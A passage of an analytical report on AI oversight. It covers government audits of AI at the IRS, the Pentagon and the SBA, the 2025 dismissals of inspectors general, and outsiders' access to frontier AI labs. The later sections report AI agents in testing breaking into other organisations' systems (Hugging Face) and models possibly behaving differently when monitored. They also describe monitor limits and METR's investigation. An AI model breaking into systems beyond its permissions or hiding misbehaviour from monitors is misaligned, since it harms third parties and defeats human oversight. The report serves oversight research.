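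TIGTA's next audit of the whole portfolio is dated 24 September 2026. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS by then had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The auditors also looked for records of data checks for five of the uses. One had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents, according to Bracken (2026) in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

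IRS managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked their data. Officials in the unit responsible for the inventory agreed that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made improving them a priority. Because records are missing, nobody can confirm what the checks covered, or repeat them once the people who did them have left, though this doesn't show that the data were bad.

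TIGTA recommended a standard procedure for checking data and recording the results, and the IRS said it had already introduced one. TIGTA also recommended that the IRS follow the White House rule on high-impact AI. The IRS agreed and said that by November 2026, seven months after the rule's deadline, it would complete impact assessments of the high-impact AI it was already using.

GAO had already criticised missing documentation for models that select tax returns for audit in 2024, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. TIGTA examined audit selection in May 2025 and found that the existing models led to many audits that did not change the taxpayer's bill, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. TIGTA recommended using the results of completed audits to improve the AI models and measuring whether the models delivered the expected benefits.

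| Report on the IRS | Main criticism | State of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| TIGTA, November 2024 | No reliable list of AI projects; governance arrangements unfinished | Both open a year later |
| TIGTA, May 2025 | Too little use of audit results to check and improve models | All three open in January 2026 |
| GAO, March 2026 | Incomplete inventory; too few skilled staff | IRS accepted all eight |
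| TIGTA, September 2026 | Unfinished risk assessments; missing records of data checks | IRS agreed and said it had introduced the data procedure |

The IRS has made some progress since 2023, when the auditors could not get a stable list of its AI projects. But in each report the auditors found the IRS developing or using AI before finishing the procedures for controlling it. Counts of open recommendations can be misleading. For example, the tracking page for the May 2025 audit shows six because it lists each of the three twice.

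### Ten military AI uses out of 378

The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory requirement, as GAO notes in a report on generative AI. Department officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI uses in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. One of the department's main AI projects, Maven, detects objects in images and video to help commanders find them.

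The department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the policy, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out, so they need to coordinate. A working council is supposed to help them do this, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about GAO's findings. Officials blamed other priorities. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during those months that collaboration would have helped solve. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

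The office had also filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

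GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Air Force complained of a lack of transparency about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. GAO does not generalise from these answers, which cover less than 3% of the reported uses.

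The department also changed its standard while GAO was working. In January 2026, a new strategy defined Responsible AI as using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Such changes make it harder to audit an agency against its own policy, because the agency can comply by rewriting the policy.

### Recommendations to the Defense Department since 2022

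GAO's two new recommendations were that the council have a charter and that the office address its staffing needs. The department agreed with both. GAO also recommended that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which Congress can require by law but GAO cannot.

GAO had earlier made seven recommendations about strategy, inventories and collaboration in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It added three in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) after finding that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce.

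| Date | Recommendation | State |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Make future AI strategies comprehensive | Closed after a new strategy in November 2023 |
| March 2022 | Set procedures for reviewing the strategy | Closed after guidance in March 2024 |
| March 2022 | Plan the work needed for an AI inventory and budget data | Closed after the department gave the White House budget office a plan |
| March 2022 | Define outcomes and performance indicators | Closed after the 2023 strategy and 2024 guidance |
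| March 2022 | Plan the launch of a shared AI development platform | Closed; the department replaced the platform |
| March 2022 | Adopt common AI terms | Closed after a memo in September 2023 |
| March 2022 | Define who does what when organisations collaborate on AI | Open; expected by April 2027 |
| December 2023 | Define and identify the AI workforce (three recommendations) | Not all carried out by May 2026 |

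When the department issued its new strategy in 2023, all seven of the 2022 recommendations were still open, according to DefenseScoop's *Government watchdog prepares to assess Pentagon's revamped AI strategy* (2023). GAO has since closed six, which suggests that persistent follow-up works, but it closed most of them because the department had issued a document. For example, the department promised in the 2023 strategy to establish performance indicators, and guidance the next year described a process for measuring performance. GAO closed the recommendation on that basis, though neither document showed that anyone had measured how well a system worked.

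The open recommendation from 2022 concerns the same weakness that GAO found in 2026. In September 2024 officials expected to publish a charter for the AI office the following month, and then a directive on who does what. The charter appeared in November 2024, but the department reorganised the office and had to revise it. Finishing both documents will have taken five years if the department meets its current estimate. From the start, the department only partially agreed with the workforce recommendations, MeriTalk reported.

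### The Small Business Administration's missing entries

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk. It published its first in March 2026. Officials could not explain the gap, citing missing documentation and staff turnover, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on AI and small business programmes. GAO recommended that the SBA set up procedures for reporting its AI uses.

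Four months later the SBA's inspector general criticised the inventory again. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the agency also had no finished AI strategy or policy on generative AI, and that its AI governance board had not met. The agency agreed to all six recommendations.

The inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, and considered the pilot a high-impact use. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. Bracken links the pilot to a $300,000 contract that the agency signed with the data company Palantir two months before publishing its inventory. Auditors can catch such omissions by comparing contracts with the inventory.

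### What a list of AI uses can't show

A portfolio audit can reveal that a whole agency lacks a working AI board or a procedure for checking data, which an audit of one system might treat as a local lapse. Portfolio audits are also fairly easy to repeat. But auditors who rely on the agency's list will miss the systems that officials forgot or chose not to report. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) reports about 84 AI uses and updates its list through yearly self-reporting. Its inspector general warned that this can create a "false sense of security", according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends that the department review its inventory continually.

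Small samples are another limitation. TIGTA found no testing documents in four of five IRS cases. Even if those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all cases without testing documents would be 28% to 99%. A random sample of 50 with the same proportion would narrow the interval to roughly 66% to 90%.

Portfolio auditors also rarely test a model, so their audits share the main weakness of the Dutch framework. At the IRS, they asked whether staff had kept records of their own tests. TIGTA went further in a June 2026 audit of the agency's chat services, examining usage reports and live chats. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, one report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, though the system allows only three. An auditor who only confirmed that the IRS produced usage reports would have missed the error.

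### Fewer people to check AI output

Many agencies answer concerns about AI by promising that a person will review its output. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at USDA, told a conference in October 2026 that this was "untenable" because the government no longer has the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a very good system for managing risk. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said at the same conference that he still wanted humans in the loop.

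Rojas is right that review takes people, but his own department, USDA, did not meet his condition. It missed the April 2026 deadline for minimum risk practices, and its inspector general found that it had prioritized introducing AI over cybersecurity and governance controls, according to MeriTalk.

The IRS faces a similar problem. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its chief now wants an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). TIGTA considers the remaining headcount consistent with past levels but found that many experienced employees had left (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*). FedScoop reported that an IRS official told GAO the agency might shelve a model that flags tax returns because it may no longer have the staff to audit them. Fewer audits would also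 produce less data for training other models.

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 AI-drafted letters a day, and 40 employees check all of them, 25 each. If ten employees leave and the daily volume doubles to 2,000, the remaining 30 can check only 750 letters, or 37.5%, unless they spend less time on each. Checking a random 750 would still give a good estimate of the error rate, but the agency would send the other 1,250 unchecked. The estimate would also depend on reviewers knowing the tax rules well enough to recognise a mistake.

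## The removal of United States inspectors general in 2025

The offices that audit federal AI have lost staff too, and many have lost their leaders. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of most large federal agencies. Among them were the inspectors general of the VA, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, whose offices all criticised their agencies' AI the following year. The dismissals tested how well oversight works when the president can remove the people who examine his government.

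### The January dismissals

The White House sent the same two-sentence email to each inspector general it dismissed, citing "changing priorities." The dismissals took effect immediately, and agency heads then cut off the inspectors general from devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Storch v. Hegseth*. Many news reports counted 17 dismissals, but the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 18. Among cabinet-level agencies, only the inspectors general at Justice and Homeland Security kept their posts, according to Cornett's *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (2025).

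When reporters asked why he had fired the inspectors general, Trump said he didn't know them, but that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs. By October 2025 he had dismissed 17, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency*. Six of those were his own first-term appointees and eight were President Biden's.

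The one precedent was in 1981, when Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general on his first day as president, then renominated five after members of both parties objected. From then until 2025, inspectors general kept their posts when a new president took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025). Presidents did remove individual inspectors general at other times, and Congress responded by requiring 30 days' notice in 2008 and detailed reasons in 2022.

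### The president's claim and Congress's claim

The law allows the president to remove an inspector general without proving misconduct. The dispute is over whether he must first notify Congress, give his reasons and wait.

The president's argument starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives him the executive power. Inspectors general work in the executive branch and can issue subpoenas, and their agents can make arrests. On this argument, if the president cannot remove them, voters cannot hold him responsible for what they do. Eric Soskin, one of the inspectors general Trump dismissed, defended this power in a court filing, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025). According to America First Legal, a conservative group that worked on the brief, Soskin argues that presidents can remove appointees at will by default and that the few exceptions do not cover inspectors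 general. The government also argued that the president did not have to wait 30 days after giving notice, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*.

Congress argues that it needs reliable information about the agencies it funds. The 30-day notice period gives legislators time to ask how a removal would affect current investigations, and gives the office time to hand those investigations over. The president generally may not put an inspector general on leave during this period unless he finds that the person poses a threat, so the office could use the time to publish urgent findings. Senators Grassley, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to Trump to demand the notice and reasons he had not given.

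Congress's claim is the more modest of the two. A president could still remove any inspector general a month after giving notice and reasons. But he would have to give a specific reason for each person, and "changing priorities" did not meet that requirement.

### What the courts have decided

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on 12 February 2025. On 24 September Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she wrote that losing 30 days of work was not "irreparable harm". If she had reinstated them, the president could also have given proper notice and removed them again a month later.

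This reasoning makes the notice rule very hard to enforce. If a judge will not reinstate an inspector general, a president who ignores the rule risks little more than a bill for back pay. Law & Crime reports that Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related case about the Federal Trade Commission.

The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, 6–3 on 29 June 2026. It held that Congress cannot limit the president to removing the commission's members "for cause", meaning for failings such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority overruled a 1935 precedent, reasoning that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the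 decision upset more than a century of law and practice.

The ruling did not deal with inspectors general or with notice periods, but it weakens the reform that Congress had discussed most often, which was to allow removal only for cause. Supporters of that reform still have two arguments:

- The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out the law "against private parties". Inspectors general mainly examine their own agencies, though they also investigate contractors.
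- The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials whom agency heads appoint. Half of the 70 federal inspectors general get their jobs this way, mostly at smaller bodies.

The inspectors general's lawsuit resumed after the ruling. On 20 July 2026 Reyes set a timetable for both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Reinstatement was no longer realistic, so the remaining questions were whether she would formally declare the dismissals unlawful and award back pay.

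The auditors who work for inspectors general are civil servants, and so far they have stronger protection from dismissal than the inspectors general themselves. In October 2026 another federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that the administration could not rely on Article II to dismiss a prosecutor without following civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December a judge allowed an immigration judge to challenge a similar dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If higher courts agree, removing an office's auditors will be much harder than removing its head.

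### Money for the joint council

Federal inspectors general share a council that trains their staff, organises reviews of each office's work and recommends candidates for vacant posts. It also runs oversight.gov, where the public can search most of their reports. The offices pay for most of this from their own budgets.

In September 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, decided not to release the council's money. The council effectively shut down for more than a month. Oversight.gov went offline, along with several offices' websites and online forms for reporting fraud. OMB released money in November.

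Inspectors general depend on publicity. By withholding this money, OMB made many of their reports hard to find without dismissing anyone or cutting any office's budget. The large offices' separate budget lines did not protect the services they shared.

### Vacancies, staff and reports

When Trump took office, nearly 70% of presidentially appointed inspector general posts had a confirmed holder. By October 2025, more than three quarters were vacant. The vacancy rate had fallen to 55% by the end of the year, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, an analysis by the government ethics group CREW. Some of these vacancies predated the dismissals. The Treasury, for example, had not had a confirmed inspector general since 2019.

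Acting heads have the same legal powers as confirmed inspectors general and are often experienced staff from the office. But an acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will decide who gets it. Time limits on acting service can also disrupt an office. Don Berthiaume ran the Justice Department's office from October 2025 until January 2026, when those limits forced him to step down. By May he was a senior adviser there and Trump's nominee to lead it, according to Government Executive (2026). In June the office's organisation chart showed the posts of inspector general and deputy both vacant (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2026).

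Most of the confirmed replacements had worked in one of Trump's administrations, though his more recent nominees generally had experience in an inspector general's office.

In *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Pasternak (2026) used federal personnel data to compare staff numbers at inspector general offices in 2024 and 2026, and found that they fell by about 12% overall.

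| Office | Inspector general dismissed in January 2025? | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Yes | 1,179 | 990 | 16% |
| Defense | Yes | 1,874 | 1,616 | 14% |
| Agriculture | Yes | 423 | 366 | 13% |
| Health and Human Services | Yes | 1,544 | 1,359 | 12% |
| Justice | No | 574 | 500 | 13% |
| Homeland Security | No | 795 | 700 | 12% |

Justice and Homeland Security lost almost as large a share of their staff as the others, although their inspectors general were not dismissed in January. The wider cuts to the federal workforce therefore probably caused more of the losses than the dismissals did.

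The evidence on output is also weak. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 guide to inspectors general cites an early analysis that found some offices published far fewer reports than usual between October 2025 and March 2026. But a government shutdown took up the first six weeks of that period, and the offices had fewer staff. Counting reports also cannot show whether the reports became less critical.

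Two later dismissals are more worrying because of their timing. On 10 February 2025, Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had undermined checks on $8.2 billion of humanitarian aid. Trump dismissed him the next day. On 23 May, René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told Congress that the department was denying her office documents and interviews. Trump replaced her 12 days later. The timing does not prove that the reports caused the removals, but other inspectors general could reasonably have concluded that criticism was risky. If some then avoided sensitive subjects, the public would not know which reports they had decided not to write.

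An inspector general can also stay in office but lose access to information. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, told Congress in March 2026 that his department had "systematically obstructed" his office. The department had refused or withdrawn access to at least eight databases, including records of border crossings and the system that screens airline passengers. Auditors would need records like these to recalculate the results of a screening algorithm. Because Cuffari was still in office, he could at least report the problem to Congress.

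### Critical AI findings at the VA

The VA's inspector general, Michael Missal, was among those Trump dismissed in January 2025. His successor, Cheryl Mason, had spent the first half of that year advising Doug Collins, the secretary of the department she would be responsible for examining. The Senate confirmed her on 31 July by 53 votes to 45, according to for250more's *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025*, and she took over in August.

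Her office opened its review of the VA's chat tools that October, after she arrived, so she did not inherit it from Missal. It published critical findings in January and June 2026 that contradicted the reasoning of the VA's AI leaders. The Agriculture Department's office also criticised its department's AI in 2026, the year a former adviser to the agriculture secretary took over as inspector general. An office can still produce critical work after a president has replaced its head with an insider. Most of the staff who gather the evidence stay, and they keep the same legal access and professional standards.

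But these cases do not rule out the possibility that the dismissals did harm. Safeguards for chat tools are a fairly technical subject, and criticising them is less risky than criticising a policy that matters to the president or the secretary. People outside the office also cannot tell whether Missal would have made stronger recommendations, or whether the office has dropped or softened other reviews since he left. In Australia, it took a Royal Commission to reveal what the Ombudsman had cut from the draft report on Robodebt. A fairer test would compare the drafts and abandoned projects of many offices before and after 2025, but the offices do not normally publish these.

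An earlier removal affected AI oversight in the intelligence agencies. In 2019 their inspector general, Michael Atkinson, called for investment in overseeing the AI that the agencies were developing. Trump removed him in April 2020. American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* describes how Atkinson had passed a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine to Congress. Atkinson believed that this was why he lost his job, and there is no sign that his views on AI played a part. However, much of what intelligence agencies do with AI is secret, so the public depends heavily on the few officials who can examine it. Since October 2025 the inspector general has been Christopher Fox, a former adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office he now oversees.

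### Watchdogs that answer to a parliament

Both Houses of Parliament must request the removal of the British auditor or the Australian Ombudsman, so a prime minister could not have dismissed either by email. Some US inspectors general also have more protection than those whom Trump dismissed. The Postal Service's inspector general, for example, can be removed only for cause, and only if at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the Postal Service's regulator agree in writing.

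Job security doesn't guarantee bold reports, though, as the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt showed. Parliament's protection is also limited, because a government usually controls a majority in at least one house and proposes the budget that parliament votes on, so it could still underfund a watchdog. An auditor who covers the whole government also has less time to get to know each agency than an inspector general who works inside one.

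The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security is part of a ministry, and its formal protections are no stronger than those of a US inspector general. It still published the errors in the probation service's software. Its freedom to do so depends partly on ministers' restraint, and US inspectors general had relied on similar restraint from new presidents for more than 40 years before January 2025.

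## What outsiders can examine at frontier AI companies today

The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed had a legal right to see their agencies' records, but no inspector general, ombudsman or audit office has a general right to see the records of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some laws now require frontier AI companies to disclose information about their models, but otherwise outsiders see only what the companies choose to show them.

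### What there is to monitor

Once people are using a model, a reviewer could examine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it contains | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Users' messages and the model's answers | Whether the model gives false or dangerous answers |
| Agent logs | Each step a model takes when it works on its own, such as running a command, often with its written reasoning | Whether it went beyond its instructions |
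| Automatic monitors | Alerts from software that screens conversations and agents' actions | What the monitors miss, and whether staff follow up alerts |
| Incident reports | Accounts of harm or near misses from users, customers and staff | Whether the company found and fixed the cause |
| Model updates | Dates of new versions and changes to safeguards | Whether a fault began with a particular version |
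| Customers' configurations | Instructions, tools and data that a business adds to the model | Whether a fault comes from the model or from the product built on it |

The records needed to investigate a problem with a deployed AI system are often held by different companies. Suppose an airline builds a booking assistant on a frontier model and connects it to a booking system that another firm runs. The developer updates the model, and the assistant starts cancelling flights when passengers only ask what a cancellation would cost. The airline has the conversations, the developer knows what changed in the model, and the booking firm has the cancellation records. A reviewer would need records from all three to establish the cause.

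*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes this and other difficulties. For the report, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, held three workshops with experts and reviewed 87 papers. Developers often do not know how people use their models through other companies' products, unless those companies monitor the use and report back. Some employees also use AI at work through personal accounts, which their employers cannot see. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall it.

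Frequent updates make old findings less useful, as they did for Chicago's risk scores. There is also often no agreed right answer to compare a model's output with, whereas the Dutch inspectors could check OxRec against its published formulas. And a reviewer may not know which text came from AI, as happened at the veterans' hospitals.

Incident reports could help reviewers find the worst problems, but Rao and colleagues found no settled system for sharing them. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and workshop participants were unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to publish reports that could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits.

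### Users' privacy

People discuss their health, relationships and work with chatbots, so an outsider who reads conversation logs may learn things that users have told nobody else. The time and details of someone's activity can identify them even if their name is removed. Rao and colleagues add that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that its privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing those customers' logs.

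One partial solution is to let outsiders see only summaries. Clio, an Anthropic tool, finds patterns across many conversations. But the less detail a summary contains, the less a reviewer can check. A summary might show that thousands of people asked about medicine doses, but a reviewer would need to read the answers to tell whether the doses given were right.

Government watchdogs face the same conflict, and legislators have usually resolved it by giving them the right to read personal files. An examiner of AI companies would probably need a similar right, with strict limits on copying and publishing what they read.

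### How many records a reviewer would have to read

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its conversations, and a reviewer reads n conversations chosen at random. The chance that none contains a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the reviewer needs that probability to be no more than 5%, which happens when np is about 3 or more. The reviewer therefore needs to read about 3/p conversations.

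| How often the failure occurs | Conversations to read | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours, or half a working year |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100,000 hours, or 50 working years |

Reading files by hand works well for finding common faults. The Chicago inspector general's staff read 72 police stop reports, which gave them a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any practice that occurred in about 4% of such reports.

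For a popular chatbot, much rarer failures matter. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations happens 100 times a day. Some of those failures could be serious, such as helping someone plan a violent attack.

The table also understates the work. A reviewer who recognises only half of the failures has to read twice as many conversations. The reviewer may have to start again after a model update, because the earlier sample came from a different version. If a failure happens only in one customer's product, a sample from all customers may include very few relevant conversations. Sampling each large customer separately would work better, but the reviewer would first need to know who the customers are.

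Agent logs take much longer to read than conversations. A log of a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, contains roughly 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish it.

### What automatic screening adds

Software can screen every record and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers. Suppose 100 out of 1 million conversations contain a serious failure. The software flags 90 of them, along with 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 1,000. Reviewers then have about 1,090 conversations to read, which takes about 36 hours at two minutes each. About one in twelve of those conversations contains a serious failure.

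The program misses the other ten failures, which are hard to find because they are spread among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations. That is about one in 100,000, so a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of those conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

An outsider could test the screening program with less work by planting known failures. If the program flags 180 out of 200, it probably catches between 85% and 93% of failures like those. But the outsider would learn little about kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. The program may be an AI model with the same blind spots as the model it checks. Rao and colleagues also record concerns that models may behave differently when aware of being monitored, so logs that show no failures would not prove that a model behaves well when unmonitored.

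### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR.

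Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice. They spent six days on its premises in total.

| Visit | Agent logs available | Entries in the agents' shared messages |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | 150,000, then 1.2 million |
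| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | 1.2 million |

The logs, which OpenAI said it had not redacted, included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data, and they could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The logs came from a test rather than from customers, so users' privacy was much less of an obstacle than it would be in a review of ordinary use.

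**Checking for missing records.** During the second visit, the investigators tested whether they had enough of the logs. They looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the logs covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a larger set, in which the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent.

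The investigators do not suggest that OpenAI hid anything, but they would have missed most of the activity if they had accepted the first selection as complete. They could test it because the agents' messages were a second record of the same events. The Australian Ombudsman's office had no comparable test for the Robodebt documents it received in 2017. An examiner could ask a company to keep a second record of this kind.

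The logs were far too long for the three investigators to read themselves, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could have made that agent's conduct seem more innocent.

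Another problem was that about 5% of the agents in the incident had been running on the same model that the investigators used for their analysis. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to sending it confidential logs. Without AI, the investigators could not have covered this much material in the time they had.

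OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but they could not assess how OpenAI had acted. By contrast, much of the Australian Ombudsman's report on job-seeker penalties covered what officials had known and how slowly they had acted.

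**What they could publish.** The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their access, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and let the investigators paraphrase others. The two sides agreed on wording to mark the redactions. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

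The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement and about seven weeks after the incident began. None of the government watchdogs published a first finding so soon after a fault began. OpenAI gave far more help than it had agreed to, and Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

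METR took no payment, but it depends on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A British auditor has less reason to worry about this, because the law guarantees access the following year and lets the auditor decide what the final report says.

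### Other access by invitation

Companies also invite outsiders when there has been no incident. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic also shared non-public material for the review. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original, so readers can see what METR thought of the report it first received.

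For a broader report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about the risk of losing control of AI agents. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. Anthropic also offered a government body, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

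All of this access was voluntary. It lets outsiders see things that no current law would require companies to show them, such as the private reasoning of a model not on the market. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to invite anyone, and the public would never know what an investigation would have found.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has the strongest compulsory access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The European Commission lists its powers as:

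- requesting information
- requesting access to a model in order to evaluate it
- requiring a company to reduce risks
- asking a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- issuing fines

The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Unlike most government watchdogs, the AI Office can give orders as well as demand information, but it is a regulator inside the EU's executive rather than an independent auditor.

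Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission of these models and assess and reduce the risks they pose. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which companies discuss their practices with its staff, and uses its formal powers if these are not enough.

By 26 August the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

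OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The companies had a reason to answer these requests more fully because they could be fined for refusing.

By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its stronger powers in these cases. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

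Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risks properly. If the companies' legal defence succeeds, the Commission might have no right to examine a model that only the developer's staff use, even if it is more capable than the widely used models the Commission can examine.

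The AI Office is also small. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had 990 people to examine one department. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and individuals can send it complaints about AI companies through an online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Complaints could direct a small staff to problems they would not otherwise look for, as they do for an ombudsman.

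### Reports and whistleblowers in California and New York

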